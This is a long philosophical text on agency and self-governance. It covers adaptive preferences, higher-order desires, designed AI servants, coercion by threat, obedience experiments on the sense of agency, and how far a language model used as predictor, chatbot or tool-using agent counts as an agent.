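### Sour grapes and a deferential wife

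If someone really has preferences, and they cause her actions in the right way, then she has intentional agency on the standard theory. But she may still fall short of self-governance if something is wrong with the preferences themselves.

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox changes his opinion of the grapes, but Elster was mainly interested in people who stop wanting what they can't have, which he called adaptive preference formation. Unlike deliberately giving up a hopeless ambition, it happens without the person knowing or intending it. Once people stop wanting something, they no longer have a frustrated desire for it. If preference satisfaction were all that mattered, persuading people to stop wanting something would therefore be as good as giving it to them.

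A preference can also adapt to another person. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) recalls Thomas Hill's 1973 example of a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband. She buys the clothes he likes, invites his friends rather than her own, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She is content with this and thinks it is what a wife should do. She makes plans, acts on them and generally gets what she wants. Hill objects that she doesn't appreciate that she has the same moral standing as her husband. Bales adds that she seems to lack self-governance, because so many of her desires merely follow his.

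### Endorsing one's desires

Frankfurt's theory of higher-order desires is one account of what makes a desire a person's own. In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt compares three people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should determine what he does. The willing addict is pleased with his addiction and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

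The unwilling and willing addicts both take the drug because they want it, and neither could resist it. Yet Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes it freely, because he endorses the desire he acts on. On this account, self-governance depends on how a person's desires fit together, not on how many are satisfied.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order desires are only more desires. If the unwilling addict's desire for the drug can fail to be truly his own, so could his desire to be free of that desire. Perhaps he absorbed it from his parents and has never thought about it. We could require a third-order desire that endorses the second, but then we would need a fourth to endorse the third, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. But we would still need to know what makes that commitment his own.

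Watson instead distinguished what a person wants from what she values. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming may feel a sudden urge to drown it in the bath, without seeing anything good in doing so. The urge lacks authority because it conflicts with her judgement of what is worth doing, and she doesn't need a desire about her desires to see this. Watson's account explains the mother and the unwilling addict well, but it doesn't explain what is wrong in Hill's example, because the deferential wife both endorses her devotion and judges it good.

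### Values that arrive overnight

Alfred Mele (1995) described a case in which even wholehearted endorsement of one's desires seems not to be enough for self-government. Ann is a hard-working academic. Her colleague Beth works less and is happy with her life, but the dean wants more from her, so he has her values altered overnight to make her as devoted to work as Ann. Beth now wants to work, wants to be moved by this desire and believes that work is what matters. If we look only at how their present attitudes fit together, we have no reason to call Ann self-governing but not Beth.

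Frankfurt accepted this consequence for his own view. He held that if a person fully identifies with what moves her, it doesn't matter how she came to do so. Most people will find this hard to believe about Beth on her first morning. According to Mele, this is because the dean bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and gave her values that she is practically unable to shed.

Nobody chooses their first values, so a historical condition has to distinguish Beth's dean from an ordinary parent. Mele's answer does this reasonably well, since most children can later question what their parents taught them. It also allows for degrees. If Beth could reconsider her new values, met people who lived differently and ten years later still chose to work, her devotion would look much more like Ann's, although what the dean did would still be wrong.

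### When adapting is reasonable

An outsider may judge too quickly that someone's preferences are not her own. In *Minds of Their Own*, Uma Narayan (2002) discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who veil in public and live largely in seclusion. She describes them as bargaining with the rules they live under. Their options are unjustly limited, but they weigh them and choose among them. They complain that veils are uncomfortable and that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value modesty and the standing that veiling gives them, and they know what they would lose by defying their families. Narayan therefore rejects two common pictures of them, as dupes who accept the rules uncritically and as prisoners who comply entirely against their will.

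Serene Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, likewise denies that an adaptive preference must show a lack of autonomy. She defines it as a preference that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect to change in better conditions. A woman who gives her sons the best food may be harming herself, but she may also have worked out that she will depend on them when she is a widow. Treating her as unable to think for herself would be insulting, and it would encourage aid workers to overrule her when they ought to ask what she needs.

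So changing one's preferences to suit one's circumstances is not in itself a failure of self-governance. The fox may want grapes again if someone brings a ladder, and the mother may share the food differently if her daughters could also support her in old age. But the mother knows what she is giving up and why, while the fox has hidden this from himself. Hill's description doesn't make clear whether the deferential wife is more like the fox or the mother. If she had weighed her options and decided that pleasing her husband was the safest way to live, Narayan's account would fit her better than Elster's, but serving him would then no longer be what she fundamentally wants.

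### Servants who enjoy serving

Engineers may one day be able to choose a person's values before that person exists. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building robots that are persons, with intelligence like ours, and designing them to want to do work we dislike. His example is a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find sex. He argues that it isn't a slave, because slaves work against their will. He rules out changing the desires of someone who already exists, so he can condemn what the dean did to Beth. He also doesn't think it matters that the desire seems odd to us. People like to drink dried leaves in hot water, and retrievers love to fetch because people bred them to.

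Petersen poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks, with Kant, that the robot's autonomy is at stake. If the robot is capable of autonomy, we respect its ends by letting it do laundry. If it is not, we can't wrong it in this way any more than we can wrong a washing machine. The dilemma is weak because it assumes that autonomy is all or nothing. Petersen considers the possibility that autonomy comes in degrees, so that a life of laundry has less of it than a life with many ends. He replies that nobody loses a better life, because the alternative to this robot is usually no robot at all.

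Bales answers that we can wrong people without making them worse off. A husband may wrong his wife by changing her order to something healthier while she is away from the restaurant table, even if the change does her no harm. In Gregory Kavka's more extreme example, a couple has a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life.

Bales imagines a servant that is as intelligent as a human being, enjoys its work, does nothing immoral and is free to leave, but whose only desires are connected with serving. Bales thinks its makers have still impaired its autonomy, for two reasons. First, it wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human is hungry, so it resembles the deferential wife with all her independent wishes taken away. Second, its makers gave it desires that serve their interests, and no other desires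 that could lead it to question those, so by Mele's standard they compelled it to want to serve.

The first argument doesn't apply to Petersen's laundry robot, which likes clean clothes for their own sake, whatever anyone else wants. The second may apply, depending on how the robot's mind works. People can't easily shed their desire for food either, but Bales points out that this desire is only one part of a rich mental life. Petersen expects that his robot could in principle reason its way out of loving laundry, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating. A robot that can do this must care about something besides laundry, so it isn't the servant that Bales describes, and the two disagree partly because they are imagining different robots.

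Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, bases his objection on self-respect. He discusses Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who would gladly die to make a girl's life modestly better. Schwitzgebel argues that it is good to recognise every person's moral worth, and that it would be strange to exclude oneself. Klara excludes herself because her manufacturers designed her to. He admits that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure.

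Petersen has compared AI servants to people who are content to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel replies that a human dishwasher takes the job because it suits his own interests. In earlier work, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that the dishwasher also had, or should have had, a childhood in which he could explore other values and reject the ones his parents preferred. For the comparison to hold, they argued, an AI person should have a similar period before committing to washing dishes.

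The point about history bears more directly on self-governance than the point about self-respect, because someone can govern her own life and still undervalue herself. A robot could also believe that it matters as much as anyone and still love laundry. But if it has never had a chance to want anything else, its approval of its own desires is weak evidence that they are its own. Beth's approval on the first morning is weak evidence for the same reason.

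Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that making a person to serve our purposes treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for that person to live their own life freely. This seems too strong. Parents may have a child because they hope she will live freely, and it is hard to see how that hope alone wrongs her. Bales thinks a designer could leave a being's autonomy intact by choosing its goals for the sake of its flourishing and giving it real freedom to decide how to pursue them.

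Petersen accepts that if a laundry robot gave up laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. A family could pay for the robot's creation, much as people pay an obstetrician, but could not own it, and the robot could leave the next day. The family would therefore want the designers to fix its love of laundry as firmly as possible. By Mele's standard, the more firmly they fixed it, the stronger the case would be that the love was not the robot's own.

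## A bank clerk at gunpoint: coerced behaviour that looks voluntary

Designers who give a robot a fixed love of laundry interfere with what it wants, but a threat can control someone without changing her values. Suppose a man at a bank counter opens his coat just far enough for the clerk to see a gun and quietly asks for £5,000. She counts out the notes, puts them in an envelope and wishes him a good afternoon. To the next customer in the queue, this looks like an ordinary withdrawal.

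The clerk's behaviour meets nearly all the standard theory's requirements for intentional action. She wants to live and believes that the man won't shoot if she pays. She therefore intends to pay, and this intention guides her hands, whereas the climber's fear merely loosened his grip. She would also pass a version of the test that psychologists gave to rats, since she would stop counting out the money if she saw that the gun was a toy. She uses skill too, keeping her voice level so that nobody in the queue startles the man, and perhaps picking out notes whose serial numbers the bank has recorded. She goes home alive, which is what she most wants.

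It is harder to say what is missing in the clerk's case. She could refuse. She would rather not be doing this, but the same may be true of a bored clerk who serves customers only for her salary. Unlike the bored clerk, she faces a robber who has made every alternative unacceptable to get her to hand over the money. Philosophers disagree about whether this coercion takes away some of her agency or only her freedom.

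### The captain and the pushed finger

Aristotle discusses a similar case in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which a ship's captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such actions mixed but thinks they are closer to voluntary ones, because the captain chooses to throw the cargo at the time and the movement of his limbs starts in him. He contrasts the captain with someone carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to the movement.

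The robber could have opened the drawer without the clerk's choice by seizing her hand and pushing her finger onto the button. She would not then have been the one who opened it. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls this physical coercion and distinguishes it from volitional coercion, in which the victim has to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas drew a similar line. He thought that a man moves involuntarily if others drag him along, but that fear of violence does not make an action involuntary. Hobbes even held that a promise made out of fear can be binding.

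The captain's case is a good guide to what goes on in the clerk, since both give up something valuable to save a life. But nobody coerced the captain, and almost all theorists think that only people can coerce. Aristotle also mentions a case closer to the clerk's, in which a tyrant who has a man's parents and children in his power orders him to do something shameful. Unlike a storm, a tyrant responds to incentives. Clerks who readily pay make robbery more profitable, but captains who readily give up their cargo don't cause more storms. This is a reason for the law to be careful about excusing people who give in to threats, but it doesn't show that the clerk's behaviour is any less an action than the captain's.

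### What makes a threat coercive

Robert Nozick's paper "Coercion" (1969) shaped most of the later debate. Slightly simplified, his analysis implies that the robber coerces the clerk into not refusing if and only if:

1. He aims to keep her from refusing.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. According to this claim, if she refuses he will do something that makes refusing less attractive to her than paying.
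4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason for not refusing is to make it less likely that he will do it.

The onlooker cannot see whether the last condition holds. Kiener describes a victim who thinks the robber's gun is a fake but hands over the money because she pities him. Nobody has coerced her, although she faces the same man and makes the same movements as a coerced victim.

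The fourth condition means that a toy gun can coerce as well as a real one. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on Nozick's paper, points out that coercion and unfreedom therefore don't always occur together. Someone who gives in to a bluff was free to refuse, though she didn't know it. A man is unfree to rob a bank if the police would catch and punish him, but if he doesn't realise this, nobody is coercing him.

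The fifth condition is more controversial because it implies that a clerk who refuses has not been coerced, even if the robber shoots her. Most theorists accept this, but some, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that someone can use unsuccessfully. Nozick's choice makes sense if we are interested in the victim's agency, because when the clerk refuses, there is no coerced action to explain.

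The third condition is too broad because it also fits ordinary offers. For example, a travel agent who promises a holiday only to customers who pay makes not paying less attractive. Nozick therefore distinguishes threats from offers by a baseline. Refusing a threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, but refusing an offer would not. He takes the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

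| Who makes the proposal | What happens if the recipient refuses | What usually happens | What ought to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | He shoots her | No harm | No harm |
| Travel agent | No holiday | No holiday | No holiday |
| Slave owner | A beating | A beating | No beating |
| Drug supplier | No drug | The drug for $20 | No drug |

A slave owner beats his slave every day, and proposes to spare him one beating if he performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, and now demands an unpleasant task as well. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* explains that Nozick resolves such cases by using the baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, and the addict would rather have his usual deal, so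 both have received threats.

Preferences probably can't settle this. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. In that case, an electricity company would be threatening its customers whenever it asked them to pay, since they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead, and added that the victim must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Moralised theories like his have trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer has a right to say this, so on such a theory he doesn't seem to be coercing anyone, though many people would say he is.

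A gunman who drops his weapon for the officer and a clerk who pays a robber may feel the same fear, make the same calculation and move with the same control. If only the clerk is coerced, coercion can't consist in a change in how her mind produces her movements. Bagnoli (2018), in *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress*, likewise denies that coercion by threat is just psychological pressure, and looks instead at the relation the coercer sets up with the victim.

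### When a threat removes responsibility

In "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973), Harry Frankfurt thinks that a person who gives in to a threat because it is sensible to do so still makes her own decision and is responsible for it. The threat removes her responsibility only if it gives her an irresistible desire to avoid the penalty, whether or not she thinks giving in is reasonable.

Another set of teaching notes, *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of a man with a pathological terror of bees. Someone threatens him with a sting unless he does a certain thing. He sees that putting up with the sting would be more reasonable, but his terror makes him comply. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he acts on a motive he would prefer not to be moved by.

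Three clerks could face the same gun and differ in what they do. The first reflects that the bank has insurance and hands over the money. The second has resolved never to give in to a robber again and believes that this one is bluffing, but terror makes her hand over the money against her judgement. The third trembles so badly that the notes fall from her hand and land on the robber's side of the counter. She has not handed over the money, just as Davidson's climber did not let go of the rope on purpose. The second clerk has handed it over intentionally, but Frankfurt would say that she isn't responsible for doing so, whereas he would hold the first clerk responsible.

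Being responsible for something is different from deserving blame for it. Philosophers distinguish an excuse from a justification. The second clerk has an excuse, because she could not control what she did. The first has a justification, because it is permissible to give up insured money to save a life. How much a threat can justify depends on what the coercer demands. Kiener points out that someone who killed another person because of a threat to break her windows would be no less to blame for the killing.

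Few philosophers agree with Frankfurt that coercion requires an irresistible desire. On his account, the robber coerced only the second clerk, even though he made the same threat to both and both handed over the money because of it. Frankfurt's account also allows offers to coerce. One of his examples is a man who can't resist an offer of fame, although he doesn't want to be someone who cares about it. Frankfurt also thinks the source of the pressure doesn't matter. In another example, a man takes the right-hand road because an enemy will start an avalanche if he goes left. Frankfurt thinks this man is exactly as free as one who goes right to avoid a natural avalanche.

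These results are odd as an account of what coercers do to people, but much more reasonable if the question is about self-governance, meaning whether a person's motives are her own.

### Is the clerk less of an agent?

Some people conclude that the clerk is fully an agent but unfree. This follows if we mean intentional agency, because she acts for a reason and does it well. The robber has reduced her options, but having only terrible options doesn't stop her from being an agent. Her case is even clearer if we mean minimal agency, because she is regulating how she interacts with her surroundings to stay alive.

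The other conclusion is that coercion diminishes the clerk's agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments that support this. Elinor Mason (2012) holds that a coercer treats his victim as an object to manipulate, and that his domination alienates her from what she does. Michael Garnett (2018) argues that coercion is bad for a person because it subjects her will to someone else's, whether or not it also wrongs her. We can accept both claims and still say that the clerk acts intentionally, because they concern self-governance, or who decides what she will do.

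But not every theory of self-governance supports this second conclusion. The first clerk wants to live, approves of wanting to live and would be alarmed to find that she no longer cared. On Frankfurt's account, the desire that moves her is fully her own. Bratman's account gives a similar result if she has a settled policy of never risking her life for the bank's money. To conclude that she is not governing herself, we have to add that self-governance requires freedom from other people's control.

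This is a reasonable addition, because it explains why the captain seems to govern himself in a way that the clerk does not. But it locates the problem in her relation to the robber, not in her motives. If he left, she would be in charge of what she does again without any change in what she values. The second clerk's problem is more serious, because terror has overridden her judgement. She falls short of self-governance on any of these accounts, though Mele would still say that she takes part in what she does, if only defectively.

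### The greengrocer's window

Coercion is even easier to miss when there is no gun. In *The Power of the Powerless*, reproduced by World History Commons, the Czech dissident Václav Havel describes a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Headquarters sent him the poster, and Havel assumes that most shopkeepers never think about the slogans they display. Kay explains in *Spontaneity or slogans* that the greengrocer intends to signal conformity and avoid trouble. Havel translates his message as "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", and adds that the greengrocer would be ashamed to display those words, even though they would be true.

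If nobody has ever threatened the greengrocer aloud, his situation may not meet Nozick's second condition. John Stuart Mill would probably have called it coercion anyway. He wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and observed that social intolerance leads people to disguise their views. The economist Timur Kuran later called misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". We can infer from the greengrocer's choice that he would rather display the sign than get into trouble. But we can't infer whether he wants the workers to unite, and a visitor who doesn't know about the penalty will probably conclude, wrongly, that he does.

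Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Two streets might each have ten greengrocers, all of whom display the slogan. One greengrocer on each street loses patience and takes his sign down. On the first street, a second greengrocer is willing to follow once one other has done so, a third once two others have, and so on, until all ten signs are down. The second street is the same except that the second greengrocer needs to see two others go first, so nobody follows and nine signs stay up. An observer could not have told the two streets apart the day before.

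The greengrocer could put the same sign in his window out of conviction, fear or habit, so to tell which it was, we have to ask what he would do if his circumstances changed. If he had acted from fear, he would take the sign down once he knew that the authorities had stopped punishing shops without one. He would keep it if he believed in the slogan, but he might also keep it out of habit. If headquarters stopped sending posters, a believer might make his own, whereas someone acting from habit probably wouldn't. Similarly, to tell whether the bank clerk paid out of fear or pity, we can ask whether she would still have paid if she had known that the gun was a toy.

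Such tests have limits. If an official tells the greengrocer that he may remove the sign, the greengrocer may leave it up because he suspects a trap. People can also have more than one sufficient reason. If the clerk had agreed to help the robber before he showed her the gun, she would have handed over the money without it, even if the gun alone would have been enough. Finally, the tests show only which reasons a person acts on, so we still need a baseline to decide whether someone has coerced her.

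### Does obeying orders feel like acting?

People who have harmed others under pressure often say that they were only obeying orders. They may be avoiding blame, or they may really have felt that they were not in control. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, looked for a measure that did not depend on what people say about their responsibility. They used an effect called intentional binding. When people press a key on purpose and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the interval to be shorter than when someone else moves their finger. A longer estimate might therefore indicate a weaker sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

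In the first experiment, female students worked in pairs and took turns as "agent" and "victim". The researchers analysed the results of 58 women. For 39 of them, one key moved 5p from the victim to the agent. For the other 19, it gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent 5p. A second key did no harm. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the agent pressed either key, and she estimated the delay. In 60 trials, she chose freely while the experimenter looked elsewhere, and agents did harm in slightly more than half of these. In another 60, the experimenter stood beside the agent and told her what to do each time. In one set of control trials, the experimenter pressed the agent's finger down for her, as the robber might have pushed the clerk's.

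The real delay averaged 500 milliseconds. The women's estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders didn't differ significantly from those they gave when the experimenter moved their finger. The effect of orders didn't depend significantly on whether the agent harmed the victim in a particular trial, so it seems to have come from receiving orders and not from doing harm.

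The second experiment repeated the electric-shock version with 20 women, and the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. This time the estimates averaged 366 milliseconds for free choices and 424.5 for orders. The researchers also measured the N1, a negative electrical wave that the brain produces shortly after a sound. It averaged −10.70 microvolts after free choices and −8.15 after orders, which is about a quarter weaker. The women rated their own responsibility at 87 per cent for free choices, 35 per cent for orders and 18 per cent when the experimenter moved their finger.

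"Coercion" is a strong word for these experiments, because the experimenter gave orders but did not threaten anyone, so Nozick's third condition was missing. The women were more like employees following instructions than like the clerk. Caspar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's sense of agency weakens when they have fewer options, and suggest that the same mechanism may explain their results. If so, the effect might also appear in people nobody is forcing, such as a driver following spoken directions.

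Later experiments have found the same effect. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a "commander" who told the agent when to give shocks. Agents showed a weaker sense of agency, as measured by binding, when they followed orders, and commanders also showed a weaker sense in some conditions.

*Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) dealt with two weaknesses of the 2016 design. The free trials had always come before the orders, and women who had already been victims may have wanted revenge. In the new experiment, 45 people took part online and heard recorded orders. None of them were ever victims. The researchers analysed results from 42 participants, about half of whom began with the orders. Estimates averaged 370 milliseconds under orders and 348 for free choices, whichever came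 first. The difference of about 21 milliseconds is much smaller than the 67 in the first 2016 experiment. The researchers did not check whether participants believed they were taking money from a real person.

### What the time estimates measure

Researchers disagree about whether such estimates measure the sense of agency at all. In 2012, Marc Buehner reported that binding also occurs when a machine presses the key. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button when they had not moved. Binding was as strong as when people pressed the button themselves. These results suggest that the effect comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone is acting.

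But this does not fully explain what happens under orders, because the key caused the tone just as reliably when people obeyed as when they chose. The orders must have changed the time estimates in some other way. They may have weakened the sense of agency, but they may also have changed how closely people attended to the key and the tone. Akyüz and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the estimates measure the sense of agency. People who began with orders rated their autonomy in the free trials at 4.9 on average, while people who began with free choices rated it at 7.0. Beginning with orders made no such difference to the time estimates. If the ratings and the estimates measured a single feeling, we would expect them to change together.

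The brain responses are even harder to interpret as a measure of agency. In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, the N1 was weaker when the women obeyed than when the experimenter pressed their fingers down. If a weaker N1 meant less agency, the women would have had less agency when they heard an order, found the right key and pressed it than when they let somebody else move their fingers.

Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not measure agency. The women who obeyed had to understand the order and carry it out, and they could have refused. None of this was true when the experimenter moved their finger, however similar the time estimates were. The women seem to have recognised this, since they felt about twice as responsible when they obeyed. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) suggest in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* that processes in the middle of the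 frontal lobes may help preserve a sense of accountability under coercion.

The same applies to the results with commanders. If the person who orders a shock and the person who delivers it both feel less like agents, it doesn't follow that the shock was nobody's doing. Caspar and colleagues deny that their 2016 findings justify the defence of "only obeying orders", because society can still expect people to try to resist evil.

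If the clerk was picking out notes with recorded serial numbers, she was carrying out her own plan as well as the robber's, even though she may say afterwards that it felt like watching someone else count the notes.

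## One language model in three uses: how the properties combine

The clerk takes her instructions from the robber, but she has aims of her own, such as getting home alive. A language model also takes its instructions from other people, but it is much less clear whether it has aims of its own, and the answer may depend on how people use it.

Suppose Nadia has moved out of a flat and her landlord is refusing to return her £1,200 deposit. She uses one model in three ways. As a text predictor, it continues a letter she has started, adding the words most likely to come next. As a chat assistant, it answers her questions about tenants' rights. She then turns it into an agent by giving it a place to keep notes and access to her email and files, and tells it to get the deposit back. Over the next three weeks, it finds the inventory from the day she moved in, writes to the landlord, sends him a reminder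 and fills in a claim form.

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant or an agent, but suppose Nadia uses the same model each time. Its intelligence is then the same in all three uses, yet it doesn't seem to do anything about the deposit until the third. If the third use involves more agency, that agency must come from the tools, the memory and the task, or from abilities that the model doesn't use in the other two.

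### Dung's five dimensions

Dung thinks agency has five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many situations and seeks to maintain them against disturbances. Like Dennett, Dung thinks a system has a goal if ascribing one helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A highly goal-directed system must also have goal-directed control, which psychologists test for by spoiling a rat's reward.

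Autonomy is the ability to become active without someone else's intervention. Higher levels of autonomy also require learning about the world and developing new goals. A cat, which picks up new preferences during its life, is highly autonomous. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone's help. People with locked-in syndrome can move only their eyes, and Dung considers them agents who lack efficacy but score highly on the other properties.

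Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on each other over time. A planner must have learned that some results are worth having only because they lead to others. Intentionality is acting for reasons, which Dung connects with having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons. A system has beliefs only if its information can combine with different motives, represent things and their properties, and change in response to new evidence.

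Dung makes minimal goal-directedness a condition for all the other properties. He imagines a robot that selects its movements at random. If it starts by itself and knocks over chairs, it is literally autonomous and efficacious, but its independence serves no purpose. He concludes that a system without goals isn't an agent at all. The condition is hard to dispute for planning and intentionality, since a plan always has an aim. Whether it holds for autonomy and efficacy depends more on how we define those words, but it gives the right result for the robot.

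Applied to Nadia's model, Dung's criteria give roughly these scores:

| Dimension | Text predictor | Chat assistant | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps higher |
| Autonomy | None | None | Minimal |
| Efficacy | None | None | Low if Nadia supervises it, otherwise higher |
| Planning | Little | Within one conversation | Over weeks |
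| Intentionality | Doubtful | Open | Open |

The scores for the first two uses largely follow Dung's verdicts. He says ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, and language models without extra equipment only produce text, so a person has to do everything else. He also thinks a chatbot has very limited ability to plan if it can't carry knowledge from one conversation to another. But he wrote his preprint when chatbots were the standard example, and these verdicts don't cover the agents people use in 2026. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) notes that such agents already contain components for reasoning, memory and planning. The last column extends his criteria to a kind of system he didn't assess.

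According to Dung, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, Nadia's agent has more agency than her chat assistant, although both use the same model.

Some of the scores are open to dispute. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Yet he says that we can best predict large language models by ascribing to them the goal of predicting text accurately. In use, the predictor seems more like the calculator. If it adds an unlikely word to Nadia's letter, it continues from that word without trying to repair the error. Its training pushed it towards accurate predictions, but the finished model may not pursue accuracy as a goal.

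Minimal autonomy may also be too easy to achieve. A timer that sent the chat assistant the word "continue" every minute would keep it active all day. Nadia's agent may depend on a similar device, a short program that calls the model again after each step. It would be odd if adding a timer turned a tool into an agent. Dung's higher level of autonomy is harder to reach, because a timer cannot supply learning or new goals.

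### How hard does a model try?

A system can have a goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal that someone gives them:

*goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result)*

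A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It chooses them from a set of three, four or five, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and can measure them as often as it likes. The measurements are noisy, typically off by 10 per cent. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, but the average of 16 is typically off by only 0.2.

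With five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose two models both average 16.5. The first is so bad at estimating heights that it could not have done better, so it scores 1.5/1.5 = 1. The second could have averaged 17.3, so it scores 1.5/2.3, about 0.65. To find out what a model could have done, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on parts of the task, such as estimating the height of one block, and used its errors on those parts to simulate its best performance on the whole task.

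They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, each action had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as a distraction.

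Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

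Much stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but it doesn't measure agency. A bored clerk who checks every third form would score low, but she is still acting. A thermostat would score 1, because it uses all its ability to keep the room warm. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short. If so, a low score may mean that it is pursuing two goals at once, as an animal does when it looks for food while saving energy.

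It can also be unclear what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural tests run into problems when goals are coarse or incompletely specified. If Nadia's agent accepts an offer of £1,000, it may have given up too soon, or it may have sensibly taken "get the deposit back" to mean "without months of trouble".

### Do its choices express preferences?

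In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They examined models' choices across many scenarios and asked whether a single consistent utility function could represent them, as one could represent a customer's choices between tea, coffee and cocoa. More capable models had more coherent preferences. The researchers take this as evidence that models are forming values of their own and not just repeating opinions.

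Coherence shows that the choices aren't random, but it doesn't show whose preferences they are. If Nadia types the beginning of an interview with a miser, the text predictor may continue it with answers that consistently rank everything by price. If she begins an interview with a saint, the same model may produce a different but equally consistent ranking, and there is no more reason to call one ranking the model's own than the other.

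The preferences may not be stable either. Everitt and colleagues mention that models are generally sensitive to prompt wording. A ranking would be better evidence of lasting values if it stayed the same when someone reworded the question, reordered the options or gave the model another role to play. We shouldn't require perfect stability, because people's preferences also vary with wording. But conflicting preferences cause trouble in a person's life, while a model that answers thousands of unconnected questions may never have to reconcile its answers.

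Stated preferences also need to match behaviour. If the chat assistant says it prefers honesty, we can check whether the agent writes the landlord an honest letter when a lie would get the money back sooner. The statement and the honest letter together would be much better evidence of a preference than either alone.

### Looking inside

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how the language model GPT-OSS-20B behaves and examined what happens inside it. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and a goal, and it had to reach the goal one step at a time. There were 300 grids, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and the model tried each one ten times. It did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

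In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

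Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it resembles Adler's mutant bacteria, which swim towards sugar they can't use. The comparison is only partly fair, because the model usually left the key alone when the door was gone, whereas the sugar's uselessness couldn't affect how the mutants swam.

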